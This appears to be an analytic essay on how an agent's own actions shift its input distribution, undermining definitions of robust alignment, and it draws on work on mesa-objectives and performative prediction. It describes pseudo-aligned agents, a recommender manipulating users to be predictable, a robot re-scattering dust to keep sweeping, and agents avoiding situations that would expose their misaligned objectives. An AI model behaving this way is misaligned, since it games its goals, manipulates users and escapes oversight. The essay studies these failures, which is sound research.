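# Distribution shift caused by an agent's own actions, and what it does to definitions of robust alignment

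## What robust alignment means and where the circularity arises

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it encounters later. It is a common reason why systems that do well in testing do badly in use. It also matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because a system can learn a goal that differs from the intended one but leads to the same behavior on the training data. When the data change, the two goals can lead to different behavior.

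A system that acts produces part of the data it later meets, although discussions of distribution shift usually assume that the change comes from outside the system. A recommender, for example, influences what its users come to like, and a software agent that edits files later reads the edited files. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with agents built on language models, calls shift especially difficult for agents for this reason. This feedback also complicates the definition of an aligned system. Suppose alignment means having the right objective on the inputs the system will meet. If the system's objective helps determine those inputs, nobody can set the standard for judging the system without first examining it.

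### Policy, return and regret

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state, over and over. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard notation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s): the probability of taking action a in state s. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects,

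G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In tasks that end after a limited number of steps γ can equal 1, and the return is then a plain sum.

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available. With V(π) for the expected return of policy π,

regret(π) = max V(π′) − V(π),

where the maximum runs over all available policies π′. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use this definition for families of environments such as maze layouts, taking the shortfall in each layout and averaging. High regret has more than one possible cause. A clumsy agent with the right objective can have as much of it as a skilful agent with the wrong one.

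### Base objective, learned objective, and their agreement

The definitions of alignment discussed here come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A training process such as gradient descent searches through possible systems and keeps those that score well on a criterion called the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The resulting system may itself be an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that rank high on a criterion of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call this criterion the mesa-objective; "learned objective" is a plainer name. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the learned objective is whatever the training process found that performed well.

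Many trained systems may have no learned objective, since a system can consist of heuristics without any inner search. In 2019 the paper presented learned optimizers as mainly a prospect for more advanced systems. The base objective may also poorly capture what the designers wanted, a gap that Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem. The inner alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and the learned objective, and robust alignment concerns only this inner gap.

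Hubinger and colleagues call a system robustly aligned if its learned objective will "robustly agree with the base objective across distributions". They call it pseudo-aligned if the two objectives match on the data already used in training but do not agree "robustly across possible future data", which includes data from testing, deployment and further training. In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An objective that gives a reward of 1 for reaching anything red produces identical scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

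The phrase "across distributions" is ambiguous because it gives no range. If it covers every conceivable distribution, the learned objective has to match the base objective even in situations that will never arise. The weaker and more common reading covers only the distributions the system may encounter, which causes problems when the system influences what it encounters. The parenthesis about further training also widens the scope, since developers may train the next version of a system on data that the current version helped to produce.

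The paper's glossary defines a robustly aligned system slightly differently, as one that "robustly optimizes for the base objective across distributions". The definition based on agreement compares two functions, while the glossary's concerns what the system pursues. Two objectives can assign different numbers to a situation and still favour the same action in it, so a system could fail the first definition and arguably meet the second.

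### External shift and self-caused shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give a simple case of external shift. A program learns to predict car crashes from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. The snow would have fallen without the program. They contrast this with auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), a change in a system's inputs that its own predictions or actions cause. Take a recommender that its operators score on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better. It can also raise it by changing its users, or driving some of them away, until those who remain are easier to predict. (Krueger and colleagues ran experiments on which training methods lead a system to exploit that possibility.)

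ADS is not in itself a defect. A collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which prevents the collisions it predicts and so changes its data. Reinforcement learning agents are likewise meant to steer towards better states. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, similarly argues that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish a failure. So a sensible definition of robust alignment cannot simply forbid systems from affecting their inputs.

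Much of the alignment literature nonetheless works with external shift. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a mouse in mazes where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" mostly reward the same behaviour. They model deployment as an increase in the share of mazes that can separate the two goals, from α in training to β afterwards. The modeller sets both shares in advance, and nothing the mouse does in one maze affects which mazes come next. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) likewise traces the mismatch between base and learned objectives to "environmental change", in which a correlation the system relied on in training stops holding. In both cases, an evaluator could write down the test distribution before seeing the system.

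Distribution shifts also differ in what changes, regardless of who causes them. Let x be an input and y its correct label or outcome. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the frequency of the inputs, and concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between an input and its outcome. Krueger and colleagues illustrate both with self-caused changes in news recommendation. Inflammatory content may cause covariate shift by attracting readers with extreme views and putting off moderate ones, which changes who the users are. Exposure to a fake story can cause concept shift by making a reader find it more credible later, which changes how that reader responds to the same content.

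Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on what the system observes. If the crash predictor has a sensor for road conditions, snow brings unfamiliar inputs. If it has none, a winter road produces the same inputs as a summer road but has a different crash rate, so the shift is in P(y | x). Familiar inputs therefore do not guarantee familiar conditions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also observes. Under covariate shift, an agent encounters different situations, but the base objective values each of them as before. Concept shift is more difficult because the right answer within a situation changes. Covariate shift alone is enough for the circularity to arise.

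Wibowo and colleagues complain that researchers in reinforcement learning use "distributional shift" inconsistently. They propose reserving the term for changes in the mechanisms that generate the interaction: how episodes start, what the agent can observe, how the hardware carries out its policy, how the environment responds, and how rewards arise. If obstacles move one cell per step under a constant rule, the observations keep changing, but there is no shift in this sense. Nor is there a shift if an agent visits new states only because learning has changed its policy. Much of ADS would therefore not count as shift, at least if the model of the environment already includes how users react to recommendations. This narrower usage makes sense for comparing benchmarks, but it does not resolve the problem for alignment, because Hubinger and colleagues define pseudo-alignment by the data a system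 may encounter, and those data change whether or not any mechanism does.

### The circle, step by step

Write B for the base objective and L for the learned one.

1. Training produces a system with the learned objective L.
2. L, together with the system's abilities and its picture of the world, fixes a policy π.
3. The policy and the rules of the environment together fix how often the system meets each situation. Call this distribution d.
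4. To decide whether L is robustly aligned, an evaluator compares L with B on situations drawn from d.

The last step leads back to L, because a different learned objective would have produced a different d. A policy can change the situations it meets by going to one place rather than another, even while the environment's underlying rules stay fixed. For predictive models, the link in step 3 is called the distribution map, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) introduced.

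A little algebra shows what goes wrong when one compares two systems. Let A(L, d) be the average gap between L and B on situations drawn from d; this is only one crude way to measure disagreement, but it will do. Suppose developers replace L by a new objective L′, which leads to a new distribution d′. The change in measured disagreement splits into two parts:

A(L′, d′) − A(L, d) = [A(L′, d) − A(L, d)] + [A(L′, d′) − A(L′, d)]

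The left bracket is the effect of changing the objective while the situations stay fixed, which is what we hope to measure. The right bracket is the effect of then changing the situations under the new objective. When the shift is purely external, both systems face the same distribution, so the right bracket is zero and every improvement in the score is an improvement in the objective. When the shift is self-caused, the total can fall even if the left bracket is zero or positive, because the new system avoids situations where it would disagree with B.

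The degree of circularity therefore depends on how much the system influences d. A classifier that sorts an archive of old photographs has no influence on d, while an agent that decides where to go, which tools to call and whom to write to may determine almost all of it.

### What "circular" can mean

The word covers three difficulties, and curing one of them can leave the others as they were.

The mildest form of circularity is self-reference, where the standard for judging a system mentions the system. This creates no paradox. Engineers include a bridge's own weight when they calculate its load, and similarly, given a particular L, one can work out the policy, then the situations, then the disagreement, and arrive at a definite number. But self-reference makes evaluation harder in practice. Evaluators can no longer score all candidates on a common test set, and to find out what a given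 system will meet, they have to run it or simulate it faithfully. Running it is a poor option if some of the situations it would bring about are dangerous.

Developers often respond to a shift by retraining on recent data, but the retrained system then produces new data. Ideally, repeated retraining would reach a fixed point, a system that retraining leaves unchanged, but it may never do so. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall a simple example in which the model is one number θ between 0 and 1, the outcome is z, and the loss is (z − θ)². The outcome is 0 whenever θ is above ½, and 1 otherwise. Deploying θ = 1 makes the outcome 0, so retraining gives θ = 0. Deploying θ = 0 makes the outcome 1, so retraining gives θ = 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever.

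The example is artificial, but similar jumps occur in practice wherever people act on a cutoff. Schools often assign extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and Farina and Perdomo point to Wisconsin data in which the actual likelihood of graduating jumps at that threshold.

If the rule is reversed, so that the outcome is 1 when θ is above ½ and 0 otherwise, there are two fixed points, 0 and 1. Where retraining ends up then depends on where it began. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), a study of forecasts that influence what they forecast, notes the same dependence on "contingent facts such as initialization". Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, summarize earlier results showing that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model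 under restrictive conditions, namely that the loss function is well behaved and the model influences the data only weakly and smoothly. Outside those conditions, "the distribution the system will meet" may refer to no long-run distribution, or to several.

The most important difficulty for safety is that an agent's policy determines which situations occur, and therefore what evidence there is about its objective. If its learned objective ranks a certain kind of situation low, the agent avoids it, and any disagreement with the base objective there goes unobserved. This can happen without deceit, and even if the agent doesn't know it is being tested. An evaluator who tries to infer the objective from behaviour has the same problem, because they have seen the agent only in the situations it entered.

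An agent can also bring about the situations in which it does badly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that has learned to value the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. In training, this gets the floors clean. Later, the robot finds that it can scatter the dust again and keep sweeping. By doing so, it creates the conditions in which its goal visibly differs from the intended one. Krueger and colleagues similarly say that a recommender that reshapes its users has "changed the task rather than solving it as intended".

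When an agent's actions influence which cases it is tested on, the measured disagreement is still well defined, but it may not track anything we care about. Stable retraining would not remove this worry, since a system can be stable because it never gathers the data that would count against it.

### A constructed example with three agents

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An agent starts in situation O and may switch once, without penalty, to situation N. It then collects an undiscounted reward at each of ten steps in whichever situation it is in. N was closed during training, so the agent could only stay in O, but N is open after training. The agent knows the rewards its learned objective assigns and chooses the situation with the higher learned return.

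In O, the base payoff and the learned payoff are both 1 per step for every agent. In N, the payoffs differ between agents, including the base payoffs, so each agent has its own task.

| Agent | Base payoff in N | Learned payoff in N | Choice | Base return | Best possible base return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | switches to N | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | stays in O | 10 | 50 | 40 |
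| 3 | −1 | 0 | stays in O | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Agent 1 expects a return of 20 in N and 10 in O under its learned objective, so it switches to N. Under the base objective, it loses 1 at every step and ends with −10, whereas staying would have earned 10. Agent 2 expects a return of 0 in N, so it stays and earns 10, but switching would have earned 50. Agent 3 also expects a return of 0 in N and stays, and this is the best choice available to it.

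On the training data, the learned objectives of all three agents agree with the base objective. Every observation comes from O, where both objectives assign a reward of 1, so the average gap is zero for each agent. Each agent also gets a return of 10, the maximum possible with N closed, so regret in training is zero. More training data of the same kind would not distinguish the three agents from one another, or from an agent whose learned objective equals the base objective everywhere.

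In N, all three learned objectives are wrong, by 3 per step for agent 1, 5 for agent 2 and 1 for agent 3. Agent 3's error doesn't change its choice, because its learned objective and its base objective both rank O above N.

The example combines an outside change with the agents' own influence. Something other than the agent opens N, which Wibowo and colleagues would class as a change in the environment's dynamics, since the same attempt to switch now has a different result. But opening N does not by itself put it in any agent's data. Agent 1 then meets ten steps of N. Agents 2 and 3 meet ten steps of O, exactly as in training, and produce identical records, although one has a regret of 40 and the other 0. The payoffs within each situation stay fixed, so any shift is covariate shift, not concept shift. Because each agent chooses once and is never retrained, the example separates self-reference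 and the self-chosen test from the instability of retraining.

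## Judging a system on the distribution it produces

Self-reference alone doesn't create a paradox, so one can treat the circularity in the definition of robust alignment as an equation to solve. This means specifying how a system's inputs depend on the system, then looking for a system that does well on the inputs it causes.

Research on performative prediction judges predictive models on the distribution they produce. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends the fastest route home from a concert. If enough drivers take that route, it fills up and is no longer the fastest.

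### Two ways to solve the equation

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. The distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once the model is in use. Write

Risk(θ, D(θ′)) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ′)

for the loss of one model on the data that another model causes. A model's performative risk, as *Performative Prediction* defines it, is its loss on its own data:

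PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

There are two ways to ask whether a model θ* does well by this measure. It is performatively optimal if

PR(θ*) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every available θ,

so that each rival is scored on the data it would itself have caused. It is performatively stable if

PR(θ*) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every available θ,

so that each rival has to make do with the data that θ* caused. Developers who retrain a stable model on its own data have no reason to change it.

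In general, neither optimality nor stability implies the other. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference using game theory. Optimality corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a move while anticipating the other's reply. Stability corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's move is the best response to the other's current move.

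The obvious way to search for a stable model is to deploy a model, collect data, fit the best model to those data, and repeat:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

This is repeated risk minimization, an idealized form of retraining that assumes enough data to find the exact minimum each time. The map D stays fixed throughout, so deploying the same model twice must give the same distribution both times. The basic framework therefore cannot represent lasting effects of earlier models.

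### A coin that responds to its forecast

*Performative Prediction* illustrates the definitions with a biased coin. Before each toss, a forecaster sees a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true chance of heads is

½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is how strongly the coin depends directly on the feature, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The two values of X are symmetric, so only X = 1 needs to be considered. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the forecast there is 0.5 + θ and the true chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.25θ.

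A developer who ignores the pull sets θ = μ = 0.2 and forecasts 0.7. But the forecast itself raises the chance of heads to 0.75. The stable model solves θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267, and its forecast comes true exactly. For the optimum one has to minimize the performative risk, which works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

and has its lowest point at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

Splitting the loss into two parts shows where the optimum gets its advantage. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the coin's randomness, which no forecaster can remove once p is given, and the second comes from the forecast's error.

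| Model | θ | Forecast at X = 1 | True chance | Randomness | Forecast error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |

The optimal model forecasts 0.9 for an event that happens 80% of the time, so it is badly calibrated and would mislead anyone who relied on its forecast. It still has the lowest loss, because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from even odds and makes it easier to predict. Compared with the stable model, this added predictability lowers the loss by 0.019, while the miscalibration adds only 0.010.

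Retraining converges to θ = 0.267 rather than to the optimum, 0.4. Starting from the static model, θ goes from 0.2 to 0.25 to 0.2625, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 0.267. If the developer deployed the optimal model and then retrained, θ would drop from 0.4 to 0.3 in the first round and keep falling toward 0.267.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a travel-time example in which stability and optimality coincide. A forecast of a quick trip attracts drivers and slows the road, while a forecast of a slow trip keeps drivers away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and every minute of forecast delay removes a quarter of a minute of actual delay. On a rainy day the stable forecast is 38 minutes, and the trip then takes 30 + 10 − 0.25 × 8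 = 38. The loss is zero, so no model can do better. Travel time in this example has no random part, so a forecaster gains nothing by making it more predictable, as the optimal forecaster does in the coin example.

### When retraining converges

*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated risk minimization converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three symbols describe how strongly the data respond to the model and what shape the loss has.

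- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If two models are a distance δ apart in their parameters, the distributions they cause are at most εδ apart in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the curvature of the loss. On every data point, the loss as a function of θ must bend upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. The technical name is strong convexity.
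- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If a data point moves by some distance, the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β times that distance, and the same holds when θ moves.

The paper's simulation of loan applications gives sensitivity a concrete meaning. Applicants can adjust features such as their number of open credit lines, at a cost, to look less risky. Under the paper's assumed costs, each applicant's best response to a linear model is to shift these features by −εθ. The less costly the adjustment, the larger ε is.

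The reason for the condition is a short chain of inequalities. Take two models a distance δ apart and retrain both.

1. The distributions they cause differ by at most εδ.
2. The slopes of the two average losses therefore differ by at most βεδ at any given θ.
3. A function with curvature at least γ has to move its minimum by at most βεδ/γ to make up for such a change in slope.

So one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to the same fixed point from every starting point. For the coin, β and γ both equal 2, so ρ = ε = 0.25, which is the factor that multiplied the distance to 0.267 in each round.

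Each of the assumptions is necessary. *Performative Prediction* gives an example in which the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The outcome y equals εθ, and the only stable model is θ = 0. If θ is positive, y is positive too, and the loss is then lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round of retraining gives θ = 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Because the loss has no curvature, even a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that taking small gradient steps instead of fully retraining can also fail to converge once ε reaches γ/β.

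The threshold example from the introduction, in which retraining alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, violates the condition on ε instead, because the jump at ½ rules out any finite ε. The example has no stable model. It does have an optimal one, θ = ½, with a loss of ¼, but retraining would immediately move away from it.

Where stable models do exist, they may still be close to optimal ones. *Performative Prediction* shows that every stable model lies within

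2L_zε/γ

of every optimal model, where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data point. Weak feedback and strong curvature thus make the choice between the two concepts less important. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.133. The bound concerns distance between models, and it does not make the optimum easy to find. The same paper shows that the performative risk can curve downwards even when ε < γ/β, in which case a search that follows the slope downhill may end at the wrong edge of the range.

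Developers could try to meet the condition by adding a penalty on large parameters, known as regularization, which raises γ. This makes retraining more stable but the resulting forecast less accurate. With 0.5θ² added to the coin's loss, retraining converges to θ = 0.16, a forecast of 0.66 for an event with a probability of 0.74. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization may even eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

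They also show that outside the safe region, as soon as ρ slightly exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. The problem is then as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient method. The result holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. Stable models are guaranteed to exist under fairly mild conditions, including that the data respond continuously to changes in the model, so the difficulty is often finding one.

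### Stability without conditions on the data

Two papers from 2026 remove the restriction on D by changing what counts as a solution. The developer may use a mixture instead of one model, drawing a model at random from a list for each prediction. People respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data.

Farina and Perdomo show that online algorithms produce such mixtures with almost no extra work. In each round, an online algorithm chooses a model θₜ, sees a data point drawn from D(θₜ), incurs the loss and updates. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same T data points. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for any distribution map, the uniform mixture over θ₁, …, θ_T is stable up to an error of Regret/T. This error tends to zero if regret grows more slowly than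 T.

The proof is short because regret and stability both measure whether another model would have done better on the same data. (Policy regret is a different standard, which evaluates the other model on the data it would have caused.) The proof then only has to account for the differences between the data points drawn and the distributions they came from. The algorithm fixes θₜ before the data point is drawn, so these differences average out to zero.

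The theorem assumes a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm. It does not require the data to respond smoothly, so it covers thresholds. However, it does require an algorithm whose regret grows slowly, and the standard guarantees for such algorithms require a convex loss. For convex losses, gradient descent's error shrinks like 1/√T. Large neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem does not directly cover ordinary retraining of a language model.

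In the alternating example, whether a mixture is stable depends on which models it contains. Suppose the developer mixes the cycle's two models, θ = 0 and θ = 1, in equal parts. Each is wrong whenever it is used, so the average loss is 1. Half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the mixture is not stable, because a constant forecast of ½ would have had a loss of only ¼ on the same data. Farina and Perdomo instead have the developer retrain on all past data rather than only the latest batch. The forecast is then the running average of the outcomes, which settles near ½, and the loss settles near ¼. Almost all the models in the resulting mixture are close to ½, and the mixture is approximately stable although no single model is.

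In this example the stable mixture also approaches the lowest possible performative risk, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with worst cases in which stable solutions have the highest possible performative risk. A mixture can also be stable even if a few of its models do very badly on the data they cause, provided that the average is good.

Deployments can be scarcer than data, since a large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo's paper on minimal deployments addresses this with a method that repeatedly cuts the space of candidate models roughly in half. For a convex loss and k parameters, it finds a mixture that is stable up to a tolerance τ after about k·log(1/τ) deployments, while the online approach needs a number polynomial in 1/τ. When high accuracy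 is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

The same paper shows that if the loss and the data satisfy the older conditions and ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture gives one stable model. The mixture has to satisfy a slightly stronger version of stability, which the method provides. The case ρ = 1 had been an open problem. For larger ρ, averaging may fail, and the developer has to keep randomizing.

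The most relevant extension for agents may be one that drops the fixed map D. Users of a music service respond to years of recommendations, and files that an agent has edited stay edited. Farina and Perdomo let the data in each round depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. An algorithm with slowly growing regret still produces a sequence of models that no fixed model would have beaten on the data that actually appeared. This guarantee doesn't rule out a sequence of models that led to a bad state of the world and then predicted that state well.

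### Forecasts and honesty

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* examines whether a better choice of loss would make the optimal forecast honest, unlike the miscalibrated coin forecast. A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the outcome. It is strictly proper if, when forecasts cannot affect outcomes, reporting one's true beliefs is the only way to maximize the expected score. Squared loss and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both strictly proper.

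Let f(p) be the forecaster's belief about the outcome once the forecast p is public. A forecast is honest if it is a fixed point, p = f(p). Strict propriety does not guarantee that an honest forecast scores best. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and forecasts influence the outcome only mildly, yet some other forecast scores higher. Such cases are typical, because if we draw the response function f at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no optimal forecast in the interior of the range is honest.

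For squared loss and two outcomes, there is a simple formula for the error. At an optimum strictly between 0 and 1, where q is the forecast probability,

q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − ½),

where f′ is the rate at which the true chance responds to the forecast. In the coin example this gives 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, the gap between 0.9 and 0.8. When raising the forecast raises the chance, the forecaster exaggerates away from even odds, and does so more when the forecast is already extreme.

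With two outcomes and a known limit on the influence, one can design scoring rules that bring the optimal forecast as close to honest as one likes. The paper does this with exponential scores. The drawback, which every such rule shares, is that penalties differ enormously across the range, so an error near ⅔ may be penalized vastly more than the same error near ½. A model trained on such a rule might learn to be accurate near ⅔ but not near ½. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the optimal forecast arbitrarily close to honest, since some error remains that is at least proportional to the influence when the influence is small.

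The paper also estimates the size of the problem in a toy setting with five outcomes and randomly drawn linear responses. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the true distribution was 0.10. Results from random matrices are weak evidence about any real forecaster, but they are a reason to take the effect seriously.

The later paper *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasts of what would happen under each of several possible decisions. An earlier impossibility result shows that a decision-maker cannot in general rely on a single scored forecaster to find the best decision. To get around this, the paper has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest instead of changing the scoring rule.

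An alternative is to aim for stability instead of optimality. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable forecast is always honest, because it is the best report on the outcomes it causes. This is a considerable advantage for systems that only answer questions. But more than one forecast may be honest. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers act on the prediction. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. If the forecast is repeatedly updated to the probability it has just caused, it moves to 10% from any start below 60% and to 90% from any start above 60%. The bank's risk of a run therefore depends on the starting forecast, even though both end points are honest and stable.

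### Translating the framework to learned objectives

The results so far concern predictive models. Applying them to robust alignment is an interpretation, and it requires deciding what replaces the loss. In this interpretation, the learned objective L and the agent's abilities together correspond to θ, and the situations the agent brings about correspond to D(θ).

One candidate for the loss is disagreement, the gap between L and the base objective B in a given situation. The performative risk is then the average gap over the distribution the agent produces, and a system counts as robustly aligned if this average is close to zero. This is perhaps the most literal definition of agreement on the situations the system will meet.

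In the three-agent example from the introduction, this test gives the wrong answer only for agent 2. Agent 1 fails because it moves to situation N, where its learned objective disagrees with B. Agents 2 and 3 pass because they stay in O, where the gap is zero. Agent 3 should pass, but agent 2 has a regret of 40. By this measure agent 2 is stable and even optimal, because no objective can have a gap below zero.

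The other candidate for the loss is the negative of the base return. A policy is then performatively optimal if it has the highest base return of all available policies, with each policy evaluated on the situations it would bring about. This is equivalent to having zero regret. Only agent 3 has zero regret, so this choice of loss gives the correct verdict on all three agents.

Stability does not help under this second loss, because it requires only that no other policy would have earned more in the same situations. Agent 2 is stable because every policy earns 10 in ten steps of O, yet its return is 40 below optimal. Agent 1 is also stable, because every policy earns −10 in ten steps of N. All the differences in return come from choosing where to go, which stability holds fixed.

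*Performative Prediction* has a theorem that keeps stable and optimal models close together, but its assumptions fail here. As agent 2's learned payoff in N rises past 1, the agent switches all at once from ten steps of O to ten steps of N, so no finite ε describes its influence. While the agent stays in O, its data contain nothing about N, so the disagreement loss is flat in the learned payoff for N and γ is zero. Randomizing does not automatically solve this, since a mixture made up entirely of agent 2 counts as stable.

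Both features seem likely to be common among agents. Choosing between options tends to produce jumps, and an agent that avoids a place learns nothing about it. The older theorems fit predictive models with gentle, widespread effects better. If the framework is used to define robust alignment, comparing returns across policies looks like the right part to take from it. The definition would then be about results rather than objectives, however, so agent 3 passes even though it is mistaken about N.

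### The distribution map is unknown before deployment

A definition that compares policies by the situations they would cause is useful only if someone can find out what those situations are. *Performative Prediction* assumes that the decision-maker does not know D, and existing data can be a poor guide to it. Suppose the static coin model is in use, so that heads come up 75% of the time at X = 1. On data collected under that model, the static model has a loss of 0.190 and the model with θ = 0.4 has a loss of 0.210. A developer who compared them on these data would reject the θ = 0.4 model, even though its loss would be only 0.170 once it was deployed.

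The objection is much weaker for stability. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, one can check whether a model is stable by deploying it and trying to improve on it with the resulting data. Confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how every other model would do on the data it would itself produce. So the criterion that judges the three agents correctly is also harder to verify. For agent 2, the evaluator has to know what reward N yields, and ten steps in O do not reveal it.

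This problem has partial remedies. Developers who understand the environment well enough to simulate it can test as many policies as they like without touching the real world, although errors in the simulation carry over into the evaluation. Real deployments also provide detailed feedback. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare the problem to a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns about slot machines by pulling their levers, except that the developer sees the whole distribution of data that a model causes, not only a score.

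If the data respond smoothly to changes in the model, a model at distance δ from the deployed one can do better or worse on the data it would cause than on the observed data by at most L_zεδ. Developers can use this bound to rule out some models without running them. However, they need a trustworthy value of ε, and there is none for an agent that jumps from one course of action to another. The method for minimal deployments doesn't assume smoothness, but it requires deploying models. That may be acceptable for a recommender, but it may not be for an agent that could do irreversible damage the first time it runs.

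The definition may still be right, because the best available return is a fact about the environment whether or not anyone knows it, much as a drug can be safe before anyone has tested it. But optimality is of little use as a standard to apply before release without a good model of what the agent would do and what effects its actions would have.

### Low loss does not show that the change was wanted

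The other objection would hold even if D were known completely. A model can reduce its loss by changing the world, and the loss does not measure whether the change is an improvement. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One predicts that a patient will die. Doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. The other predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, so the hospital arranges follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the prediction turns out false. The first model scores better on predictive loss, even though the second led to a better outcome for the patient.

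The bank example has the same problem in a purer form. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a version of squared loss, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score. An honest forecast's expected score rises with certainty, so a near-certain bank run scores as well as an equally certain calm.

Preferring models that don't influence outcomes would not help either. Schools that predict which pupils may fail to graduate do so to change the outcome, which is one of Kehrenberg and colleagues' guiding examples. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes an appraisal view, on which influence on outcomes is potentially valuable, from a mitigation view, on which it should be counteracted. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values distort predictions until nobody can trust them, and the second may lose the benefits of influencing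 outcomes.

Defenders of the framework can reasonably answer that it does not require predictive loss. The definitions work for any loss, including one that counts deaths, bank runs or pupils who drop out. If the loss is the negative base return, a policy that causes a bad outcome scores badly even if it predicts the outcome perfectly, provided that B counts the outcome as bad. The three-agent example works because its payoffs count the bad outcome as bad.

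The answer moves the problem into the base objective. If B is predictive accuracy, as for the click-predicting recommender in the introduction, making users more predictable raises the base return. The optimal policy may do that, and a system that follows it has zero regret and agrees fully with its base objective. Such a system would be robustly aligned, and the fault would lie in outer alignment.

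## Specifying the environments instead of the inputs

Performative prediction takes the distribution map as given. For an agent, one can derive the map because the agent's inputs follow from its policy and its environment. An evaluator can therefore fix the environments in advance and let each policy generate its inputs within them. On this view, the definition of robust alignment should have specified a distribution over environments rather than inputs.

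### The formula

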